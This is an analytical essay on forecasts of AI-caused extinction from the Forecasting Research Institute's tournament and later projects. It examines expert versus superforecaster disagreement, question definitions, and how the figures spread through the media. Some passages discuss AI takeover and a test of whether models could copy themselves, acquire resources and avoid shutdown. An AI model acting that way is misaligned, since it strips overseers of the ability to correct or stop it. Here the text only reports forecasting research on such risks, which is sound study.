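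FRI's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much misjudging the pace of AI could matter. When superforecasters supposed that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, compared with 6% for AI experts who supposed the same. Even if the superforecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of AI, correcting this completely would have reduced the ratio between the two groups' forecasts only from eight to one to about six to one, so most of the disagreement is about what such machines would do.

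The superforecasters' caution about predicting large effects from AI has some support. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right, even though AI became much more capable than they had predicted. Extinction would also be an effect on the world, so forecasts of economic effects are arguably more relevant to it than forecasts of test scores. This evidence is limited, however, because a slow effect on employment doesn't rule out a sudden disaster.

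Accuracy about AI progress is also a questionable qualification for judging the risk of extinction. By Todd's count, the heads of AI companies have forecast progress best, so by that standard they would be the people to trust on whether their own products are dangerous. Few skeptics or advocates would accept that. They would object that company leaders have a commercial interest in the answer, and that knowing what a machine can do is different from knowing whether people can control it. Both objections are reasonable, and the second also applies to the AI experts, who forecast test scores better than the superforecasters did.

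The errors about progress give some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of extinction risk. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened within three years was either unlucky or overconfident. If the same person put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000, that figure deserves less trust than it did in 2022. The errors matter less for the median of 0.38%, which is less extreme, but they would still tend to push it up.

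More evidence will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Who was in each group

Another weakness of the experts' figure is that it depends on who agreed to take part. Skeptics have pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the 42% also applied to the 29 AI experts who forecast the risk of extinction, about 12 of them had attended one. If those 12 also gave the 12 highest forecasts, removing them would make the median the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers, just above the 25th percentile, which was 0.25%. The experts' figure might then be about the same as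 the superforecasters' 0.38%.

That is one extreme. If the 12 had instead answered like everyone else, removing them would change nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is nearly the same. Effective altruists generally consider nuclear extinction unlikely, and Ord's estimate for the next century was 0.1%, even though he was counting a wider range of disasters. Ties to effective altruism can therefore hardly explain the nuclear gap, and they may not be the main cause of the AI gap either. Specialists may exaggerate the dangers they study, or generalists may underrate dangers they know less about.

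Another reader suggested that personality might explain the difference. Superforecasters already forecast in their free time, but a specialist who spends four months debating existential risk with strangers is unusual and may be more open to strange ideas in general. This fits FRI's finding that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and disease. It fits less well with the near-agreement about asteroids and other natural dangers, since a tendency to expect the worst should have affected those estimates too.

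Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters. Only 39 of the 80 experts completed all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. FRI kept the forecasts of people who had left, so at least 16 of the 88 superforecasters included in the 0.38% figure didn't finish. If AI experts dropped out at the same rate as other experts, only about 14 of the 29 included in the 3% figure finished. The 3% may therefore partly reflect the views of people who hadn't heard the superforecasters' objections in full.

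### The quality of the debate

Some participants doubted that there was much of a debate. In online discussions of the results, one whom FRI had counted as a superforecaster said he wasn't really one. He thought the conversation in his group was barely better than ordinary internet comments, and that only about a third of the members joined in. One member argued that human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. A biologist who had taken part as an expert had little to contribute on AI and went along with others' predictions. That wouldn't have affected the 3%, which comes only from AI experts, but it suggests that people who knew little about AI could have shaped the discussion.

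Both sides complained. Another participant thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views. Someone who dropped out was tired of rewording the same doubts on question after question, and compared the exercise to a push poll, a survey whose questions are meant to influence the people who answer.

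These are the recollections of a few people out of 169, and people with complaints are more likely to write about their experience. But these accounts weaken arguments on both sides. Skeptics say that the superforecasters heard the best case for concern and rejected it, while people worried about AI can say that the experts kept to their figure through months of criticism. If a typical team barely talked, the debate gives little reason to put more trust in either group's figure.

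The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two reviews of the tournament report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the reviewers' suggestions with the later journal article, lists their main concerns as the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants, the handling of dropouts, and whether FRI had influenced people's answers by showing them earlier published forecasts.

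Most of the earlier forecasts for AI were around 5%, and the AI experts' initial median was 6%. The superforecasters saw the same forecasts but started at 0.5%, so seeing them could explain the gap only if the experts were much more easily influenced. That seems unlikely because the experts already knew the subject, although some may have known those forecasts for years and based their own views on them.

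A more technical criticism is that the margins of error leave out some sources of uncertainty. FRI calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from its participants' answers and seeing how much the median varied. The margins therefore reflect how much the result depends on who took part, but not each person's own uncertainty or the possibility that everyone in a group made the same mistake. A narrow margin around 0.38% means that another sample of similar superforecasters would probably have given a similar median, not that the risk itself is close to 0.38%.

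The journal article discusses anonymity, which the original report did not. In the Delphi method, an older way of collecting expert opinion, participants revise their forecasts over several rounds without knowing who said what, so that they can change their minds without embarrassment. FRI did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage, and the article concedes that this "may have been a mistake". The live calls that some participants had wanted would have reduced anonymity.

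### Other forecasters with strong records

If superforecasters deserve trust because of their strong records, forecasters with even stronger records deserve more. A reader of the tournament report looked at the people and groups whom the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out for doing especially well in his annual forecasting contest. Three of them, Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and Peter Wildeford, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that many of these people know one another.

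Metaculus and Samotsvety also gave very different estimates. Metaculus put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 4%, less than twice the superforecasters' 2.13%, while Samotsvety put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25%. The two may not have defined catastrophe in exactly the same way, but Samotsvety's figure is about six times Metaculus's, a slightly larger ratio than the one between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters.

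## What the extinction question did and did not ask

Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters may have disagreed partly because they were considering different disasters. The tournament's participants all answered the same questions, but the gap between AI experts and superforecasters still depends on which answer people quote. The experts' median probability is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100 and 5.6 times for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In percentage points, the gap is larger for catastrophe, at nearly 10 points, than for extinction, at 2.6.

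### Extinction and catastrophe

Almost any AI disaster that killed everyone would also count as a catastrophe, so the chance of extinction is roughly the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast for 2100 by its median catastrophe forecast gives a chance that a catastrophe kills everyone of about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. The experts' figure is about 1.4 times the superforecasters', while their forecast for a catastrophe was 5.6 times as high. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

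The choice of outcome matters much more for 2050. The experts' figure is 37 times the superforecasters' for extinction but only 7 times for catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in 25 AI catastrophes before 2050 would cause extinction, compared with more than one in five for the experts. The superforecasters' arguments about remote settlements and the logistics of killing everyone seem to have had the most effect on their nearer-term forecasts.

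The tournament's threshold for extinction was also very strict, at 5,000 survivors. A disaster that killed 99.99% of today's population would leave about 800,000 people, so it would count only as a catastrophe. Someone could expect a horrifying disaster and still have good reason to give extinction a tiny probability.

### Loss of control

Many people who give a p(doom) include futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control to AI, which neither of the tournament's AI risk questions covered. If AI systems took over every government in 2060 and kept everyone alive and comfortable, the correct answer to both questions would be no. A superforecaster who thought such a takeover likely could still have answered 0.38% on the extinction question.

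Philosophers who write about existential risk usually include such futures. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10%. Hadshar lists Ord's figure beside the tournament's but notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader and his deadline 20 years later. The same comparison's row for catastrophes includes a figure of about 14% from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. This is the probability that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, which could happen without killing a tenth of humanity.

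Two people who agree can seem to disagree if one gives a probability of extinction and the other gives a probability of any extremely bad outcome, often called p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a project with skeptical and concerned participants. One reader of its summary thought extremely bad outcomes about as likely as the concerned group did, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than such outcomes. A person with that ratio and a p(doom) of 15% would put extinction at 3%, the same as the tournament's AI experts. One participant in the project gave a p(doom) of 20% to 30% and put literal extinction below 5%.

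No standard ratio converts an estimate of extinction risk into an estimate of the risk of losing control to AI, because people disagree about how likely a powerful AI would be to keep humans alive. An advocate also can't add a few points to the superforecasters' 0.38% to account for loss of control, because no one can infer from their answers about deaths how likely they would have said it was.

### Timing and danger

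A forecast of extinction by 2100 also depends on both when the forecaster thinks very powerful AI will exist and what they think it would do. FRI's follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, helps to separate the two. It asked people how likely AGI was to arrive by 2070, and also asked them to suppose that it had. FRI repeated both questions for "transformative AI", which it defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

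| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (same people, in the tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, supposing transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

If AI could cause extinction only if AGI had arrived by 2070, the chance of extinction would equal the chance of AGI by then multiplied by the chance of extinction once it existed. The implied chance of AGI is then about 22% for the superforecasters (0.225% divided by 1%) and 33% for the AI experts (2% divided by 6%). For a single consistent forecaster, these would be upper limits, because some of the risk could come from AI that arrived later or fell short of AGI.

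Dividing the median overall chance of extinction by the median chance of extinction if AGI arrives doesn't necessarily give the median chance of AGI. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 5%, 50% and 80%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 20%, 0.2% and 1% respectively. Their overall chances of extinction are then 1%, 0.1% and 0.8%. The median is 0.8% overall and 1% if AGI arrives, so dividing would imply an 80% chance of AGI, but the median forecast for AGI is 50%.

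When FRI asked directly, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and the AI experts gave it 20%, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Both are about three-fifths of the implied figures. The answers could still be consistent with the extinction forecasts. A 13% chance of AGI, followed by a 1% chance of extinction, accounts for 0.13 of the superforecasters' 0.225 percentage points of extinction risk. The rest requires only a 0.11% chance of extinction if AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. For the AI experts, the same calculation requires a chance of about 1%. Neither chance is absurd, because AGI that arrived in 2080 could still kill everyone by 2100.

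On these figures, timing explains little of the gap between the groups. The experts thought AGI by 2070 was about one and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was six times as likely if AGI arrived. When advanced AI is defined instead by the burst of economic growth, the groups disagreed slightly more about timing than about danger. The experts thought the burst was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction three times as likely if it happened.

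The follow-up is also hard to compare with the tournament because the wording changed. FRI had asked in the tournament about extinction caused by AI, but in the survey it asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived and then give the probability of "human extinction", without specifying a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so if they took the new question literally, supposing that AGI had arrived hardly changed their estimate. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of extinction from AI. Most respondents probably meant that, but the fourfold increase depends on this reading.

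Respondents were also unsure about timing. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Their median probability of a year of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, even though the probability can't be lower for the later date. The AI experts were even less consistent, with medians of 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

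The tournament itself had used an easier test of advanced AI. A single system would have to answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, learn a classic Atari game, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. A superforecaster could evidently expect such a system by 2060 and still doubt that AI would replace human labor by 2070. The 22% and 33% therefore help show how extinction forecasts depend on timing, but they are poor evidence of when either group expected AGI.

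### Timelines in 2026

The difference over timing had largely disappeared by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of its regular panel. This time AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

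Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. If we include it, and set aside the problem of multiplying medians, the experts gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly three times the 13% that the tournament's superforecasters had given for 2070.

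Some of that increase comes from the definition. The 2026 question leaves out physical work, so it describes an easier target than AI that can fully substitute for human labor. The panel is also a different group of people. And the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was asking what panelists would agree on, so someone who expected AGI in 2045, followed by ten years of argument over whether it qualified, would have given a later date. FRI had run into this problem before, and revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, after readers objected that it presented a forecast of the panel's opinion as a forecast of events.

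Even so, the change means skeptics can no longer defend the 0.38% by saying, as they could in 2022, that superforecasters gave a low figure partly because they doubted AGI would come in time. Combining the 2026 timing with the earlier survey's 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 gives at least 0.4%, compared with 0.13% using the old timing. If AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the figure would rise only to 1%, though earlier arrival would also leave more time for something to go wrong.

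The superforecasters' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was still hardly higher in 2026 than in the tournament. Unless the easier definition explains this, superforecasters in 2026 must have thought AGI considerably less dangerous than those in 2022 did. A skeptic who relies on them today needs to defend that judgment, because doubts about when AGI will arrive no longer explain much of why their estimate is low.

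### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

FRI's 2023 project with skeptical and concerned participants was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they ran it.

FRI chose 11 skeptics from tournament participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the other side, FRI looked for 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them, and FRI found others among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several had good forecasting records. Because FRI chose both groups for their views, the gap between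 them doesn't show how common either view is.

The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (it was about $100 trillion in 2022) or the population stayed below 1 million. A stable AI dictatorship over billions of productive people would not have counted, so these forecasts can't be used as estimates of a broad p(doom) that includes such outcomes.

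The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's position. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group would have. Most participants said they were satisfied with the people on the other side, though a few still felt misunderstood.

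| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments may have moved the medians even less than the table suggests. The most worried skeptic's final estimate was still lower than that of the least worried concerned participant.

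The relative gap between the two groups was smaller for a less extreme outcome, as it had been in the tournament. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned participants' was 32%. That is a ratio of 32 to 1, compared with about 167 to 1 for existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

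### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might bring their views closer together. They and the FRI team came up with about 250 ideas and tested the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the long-term risk if the event happened.

The best candidate was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose disagreement was typical.

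| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and report an expected gap of 21.48 points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either figure, the best question they found is expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

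The two groups' forecasts would usually move closer because nothing alarming had happened and the concerned participants had become slightly less worried. The typical skeptic would react more strongly than Blake if evaluators found the abilities, but thought this very unlikely. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried by 2030, because a more than one-in-ten chance of moving to 1% would already put their current estimate above 0.1%.

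Several popular topics were poor tests of the disagreement between the two groups. Whether American economic growth averaged more than 4% up to 2030 made no difference to the median person's forecast in either group. If AI solved novel mathematics problems, the skeptics' median would be 0.12% and the concerned participants' 20%, slightly lower than if it didn't. So the later mathematical successes that superforecasters failed to predict would probably have done little to settle the disagreement.

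Participants would have given more weight to their own peers. If superforecasters as a group became more worried, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. This is sensible if peers change their minds only when they learn something important. But it also means each side would give a lot of weight to people whom the other side has less reason to trust.

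Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants began with the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. An event before 2030 can provide some of that evidence, but it can't easily show which starting point is better for a forecast to 2100.

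### A thousand years instead of 77

The groups were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned participants' was 40%. The outcomes included AI causing human extinction, whether deliberately, accidentally or through human misuse; misaligned AI halving the population; and AI causing average human well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

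FRI changed both the outcomes and the deadline, so the 30% can't be compared directly with the skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. A rough calculation suggests that both changes mattered. If the 30% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. That is about 19 times the 0.12% figure, so the skeptics must have expected mostly milder outcomes, later ones, or both.

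Both groups expected AI to be very capable this century. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they differed on FRI's question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 in the concerned group. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

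The reader who complained about the focus on extinction also found the question about displacement unclear. Displacement could include people following the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests, or deliberately choosing AI successors, and neither would necessarily be bad. The 405-year difference may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what displacement means.

Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger for the 80,000 Hours podcast, took the 30% to mean that even skeptics saw a real danger but thought it less urgent. That is a fair reading of their answers, and some skeptics did call their own estimates worryingly high. The 30% is a better argument for research and preparation than for emergency measures, because a danger centuries away leaves time to learn from weaker systems first. It is also even harder to check than a forecast for 2100, so an advocate who distrusts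 the skeptics' 0.12% has little reason to rely on the 30%.

### Percentages and odds

The tournament's participants gave their answers as percentages, and FRI found that the form of the question can greatly affect the answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI also recruited several hundred members of the public through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and asked them about the same dangers. The public's median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that FRI could have just asked random people on the internet.

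FRI then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asking for answers in odds. The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a one in 30 million chance means about 270.

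The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so one in a thousand sounds high and 0.1% sounds low. Another suspected the examples, and suggested showing some people percentages alongside examples of very rare events, such as dying from lightning, and others odds alongside examples of common ones, such as rolling a five. If the examples were responsible, the people who saw percentages should give lower estimates.

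A follow-up gives some support to the second explanation. When FRI removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was extremely unlikely. For them, one in 30 million was no more a considered estimate than 2% had been, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower figure is closer to the truth.

The effect would probably be smaller among the tournament's participants, who could express tiny risks as percentages without help. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and both groups put the chance of extinction from natural dangers by 2100 at about 0.004%.

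Even a much smaller effect could change the comparison between the groups. One reader considered what would happen if asking for odds made the superforecasters' estimates a thousand times lower and the experts' ten thousand times lower. The median for AI extinction would be 0.00038% among superforecasters and 0.0003% among experts, so the gap between the groups would nearly disappear. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. When Karger spoke in September 2024, FRI had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

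Examples don't always push estimates down. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, and she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, which was closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. This was a single guess about a familiar danger, and Karger didn't claim that examples would help on average.

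FRI was then running a larger experiment, led by forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, to compare ways of asking about unlikely events whose true probabilities are known. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produced more accurate answers, though Karger didn't yet know whether this would hold up. If odds and examples make people more accurate, the 0.38% and the 3% may both be much too high, but those percentages would be the better guide if odds and examples only pull answers toward the smallest number shown.

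## How the figures were passed on and whether repetition adds evidence

Most people who quote the 0.38% and the 3% have probably never read the questions behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's report is 755 pages long, according to Melton's article *Fight Club* in the investors' magazine Luckbox. The main findings listed in the institute's announcement include neither number, only the totals for all causes and a remark that the two groups disagreed most about AI. Journalists took the AI figures from the report, and other websites then copied them from the journalists. A reader who sees the same percentages in five places can easily mistake them for five separate findings.

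### From The Economist to a seller of network equipment

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* appeared on the day FRI released the report. The tournament had covered several dangers, but the headline was about AI, which had been in the news since May, when prominent figures in the field signed an open letter about the risk of extinction. The article opens with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1945 offered his colleagues a bet on whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe had already calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't, but the tournament's participants had no such calculation for AI.

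Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* briefly summarizes the article and quotes the two sentences that contain the figures. The quoted sentences round 2.13% to 2.1% but are otherwise accurate. They give the deadline and both groups' answers for both outcomes, but label only the superforecasters' figures as medians.

Digital Watch's summary leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge those figures. It doesn't name FRI, say how many people took part, give the date of the forecasts, or explain that "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity. It refers readers to The Economist for more information. On 11 July 2023 Hi-Network, which sells network equipment, reposted the summary word for word under the same title, *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* (2023).

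The University of Pennsylvania, where Tetlock teaches, also pointed its readers to The Economist. Penn Today's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes his working paper as having "forecasted the probability of an Armageddon caused by artificial intelligence". The paper reported separate forecasts from two groups, not a single probability, and one group thought extinction about eight times as likely as the other did.

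That makes four web pages, and nobody had made a new forecast for any of them.

### What other articles kept

In the Vox article *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, Matthews (2023) began with the totals for all causes. To convey their size, Matthews compared them with familiar risks, and asked whether a catastrophe could really be more likely than dying on the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a risk of about 17%. The comparison fits the experts' 20% but not the superforecasters' 9%, which is only about half the roulette risk.

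Matthews passed on more of the caveats than most. Matthews explains that the superforecasters earned their title between 2011 and 2015 by forecasting at most two years ahead, and quotes FRI's admission that their skill might not extend further. Matthews, who belongs to the effective altruism movement, also warns of groupthink among people with ties to it.

Matthews misstated one caveat by writing that 42% of "respondents" had been to an effective altruism meetup. FRI's figure was for the experts only. Among the superforecasters it was 9%, so the share of all participants was about a quarter.

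The Vox article also reports a result that the shorter accounts omit. FRI pooled the experts and superforecasters, then compared the third who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The median chance of extinction from AI was 11% in the first group and 0.115% in the second. Sorting people by how worried they are inevitably produces a large gap, but this one is nearly a hundredfold, which shows much more disagreement than the familiar figures of 3% and 0.38% suggest.

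Another Luckbox article, *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*, gives the experts' 3% but reports the superforecasters' 0.38% as "less than 1%". That is true, but a reader might imagine 0.9%, which is about a third of the experts' figure, when 0.38% is about an eighth. The article also calls the tournament "recent", whereas Melton had told Luckbox's readers that it ran from June to October 2022.

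By 2026, an account of the tournament could leave out one of the two groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an FRI tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent", which was the median for the AI experts alone. A skeptic who presented 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, as the tournament's finding would be making the same mistake.

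### Errors close to the source

Journalists weren't responsible for all the errors. Hadshar, whose write-up with FRI swaps the sizes of the two groups, also writes that the experts' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was "around four times" the superforecasters', and their forecast of extinction "around 10 times". The table in the same post gives 5.6 and 7.9. (A later FRI post on biological risks by Williams has the group sizes right.)

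The rounding exaggerates how much the groups disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. With ratios of 4 and 10, the experts seem to have thought this 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did, instead of about 1.4 times.

Hadshar also writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on how the extinction risks from AI, nuclear war and natural dangers compare, but they disagree on how AI compares with nuclear war. Ord's 10% for AI is a hundred times his 0.1% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about five times their 0.074%. A reader of FRI's announcement had worked out this difference from the same numbers.

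In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger mistakenly gave the median forecasts for extinction from all causes, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, as the figures for AI. The mistake is easy to understand, because 6% was also the AI experts' first forecast for AI alone and their later forecast on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. But Rodriguez and Harris included it in the highlights at the top of the interview page, where hurried readers are most likely to look. Anyone who copies it reports twice the AI experts' final figure and 2.6 times the superforecasters'.

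A figure of 3.9% for the AI experts is harder to explain. FRI's figure is 3%. The 3.9% appears in the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and a limited search found no earlier source. The same page also gives the superforecasters' 2.13% as 2.31%, says the tournament began in 2023, and matches FRI's later results on forecasting accuracy to the wrong tests. The 3.9% may come from the 3.99% that Hadshar lists as the Metaculus forecast of an AI catastrophe, but that is a guess, and quoting the figure isn't justified unless a source is found.

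### Counting one study five times

Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that the tournament's results ought to double those odds. The new odds are 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the same person instead doubles the odds after reading each of five articles about the tournament, they multiply the original odds by 32 and end up at 32 to 9, or about 78%.

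Skeptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. If the tournament's results should halve the odds, a probability of 10% should fall to about 5%. A skeptic who counts the same results five times would lower it to 0.35%.

A second or third article gives a reader more reason to believe that FRI reported these numbers, but not that the numbers are right, because the journalists were all describing the same answers to the same questions. An article deserves separate weight only for any new information it contains.

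In addition to the tournament figures, Matthews's Vox article cites an argument about interest rates by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish. If large investors expected human-level AI soon, they would expect to be much richer before long and would see less need to save. Companies and governments would then have to offer higher interest to attract money. Rates in July 2023 weren't exceptionally high, which suggests investors did not expect such AI soon.

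That evidence comes from people with money at stake and is independent of the tournament. But it is about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it would kill anyone, and Matthews points out that market prices in December 2019 did not reflect the coming pandemic.

Readers can double-count academic publications as easily as news articles. A paper that cites both the 2023 report and Karger and colleagues' 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting* may appear to have two sources, but both describe the same forecasts from 2022. Peer review may have improved the analysis, but the participants did not forecast again.

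A quoted figure can also come back looking like a calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a table of scenarios, one of which, "Nothing Ever Changes", represents the superforecasters. Its four inputs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and they produce exactly the familiar number:

0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.0038, or 0.38%

The paper acknowledges that these inputs are rough and were chosen to be consistent with estimates people had already given. But a reader who saw only the table might think that an economic model had confirmed the superforecasters' forecast.

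The tournament's forecasts weren't entirely independent of earlier ones. Karger told Matthews that participants who were worried about AI mentioned deferring to Ord and to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. So an advocate who cites Ord's 10% and the AI experts' 3% as two separate estimates is probably counting some of Ord's reasoning twice. A skeptic who cites the tournament's 0.38% together with the 0.12% from FRI's later project has a similar problem, since nine of the eleven skeptics in that project were superforecasters from the tournament.

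### How many independent opinions a median contains

Members of one group can also repeat each other. Averaging many forecasts works well when people make different mistakes, because estimates that are too high tend to cancel ones that are too low. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, however many people there are.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. Suppose *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of their forecasts is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

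*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 29 AI experts and an *r* of 0.3, this is 29 divided by 9.4, or about 3. The table below shows the results for both groups at several values of *r*.

| Correlation between errors | 29 AI experts count as | 88 superforecasters count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

These correlations are only illustrations. Nobody can measure the real correlation without knowing the true risk. The spread of the forecasts doesn't help, because a shared mistake moves all the forecasts together and leaves the spread unchanged. The formula describes averages, while FRI reported medians, but taking a median doesn't remove a shared mistake either.

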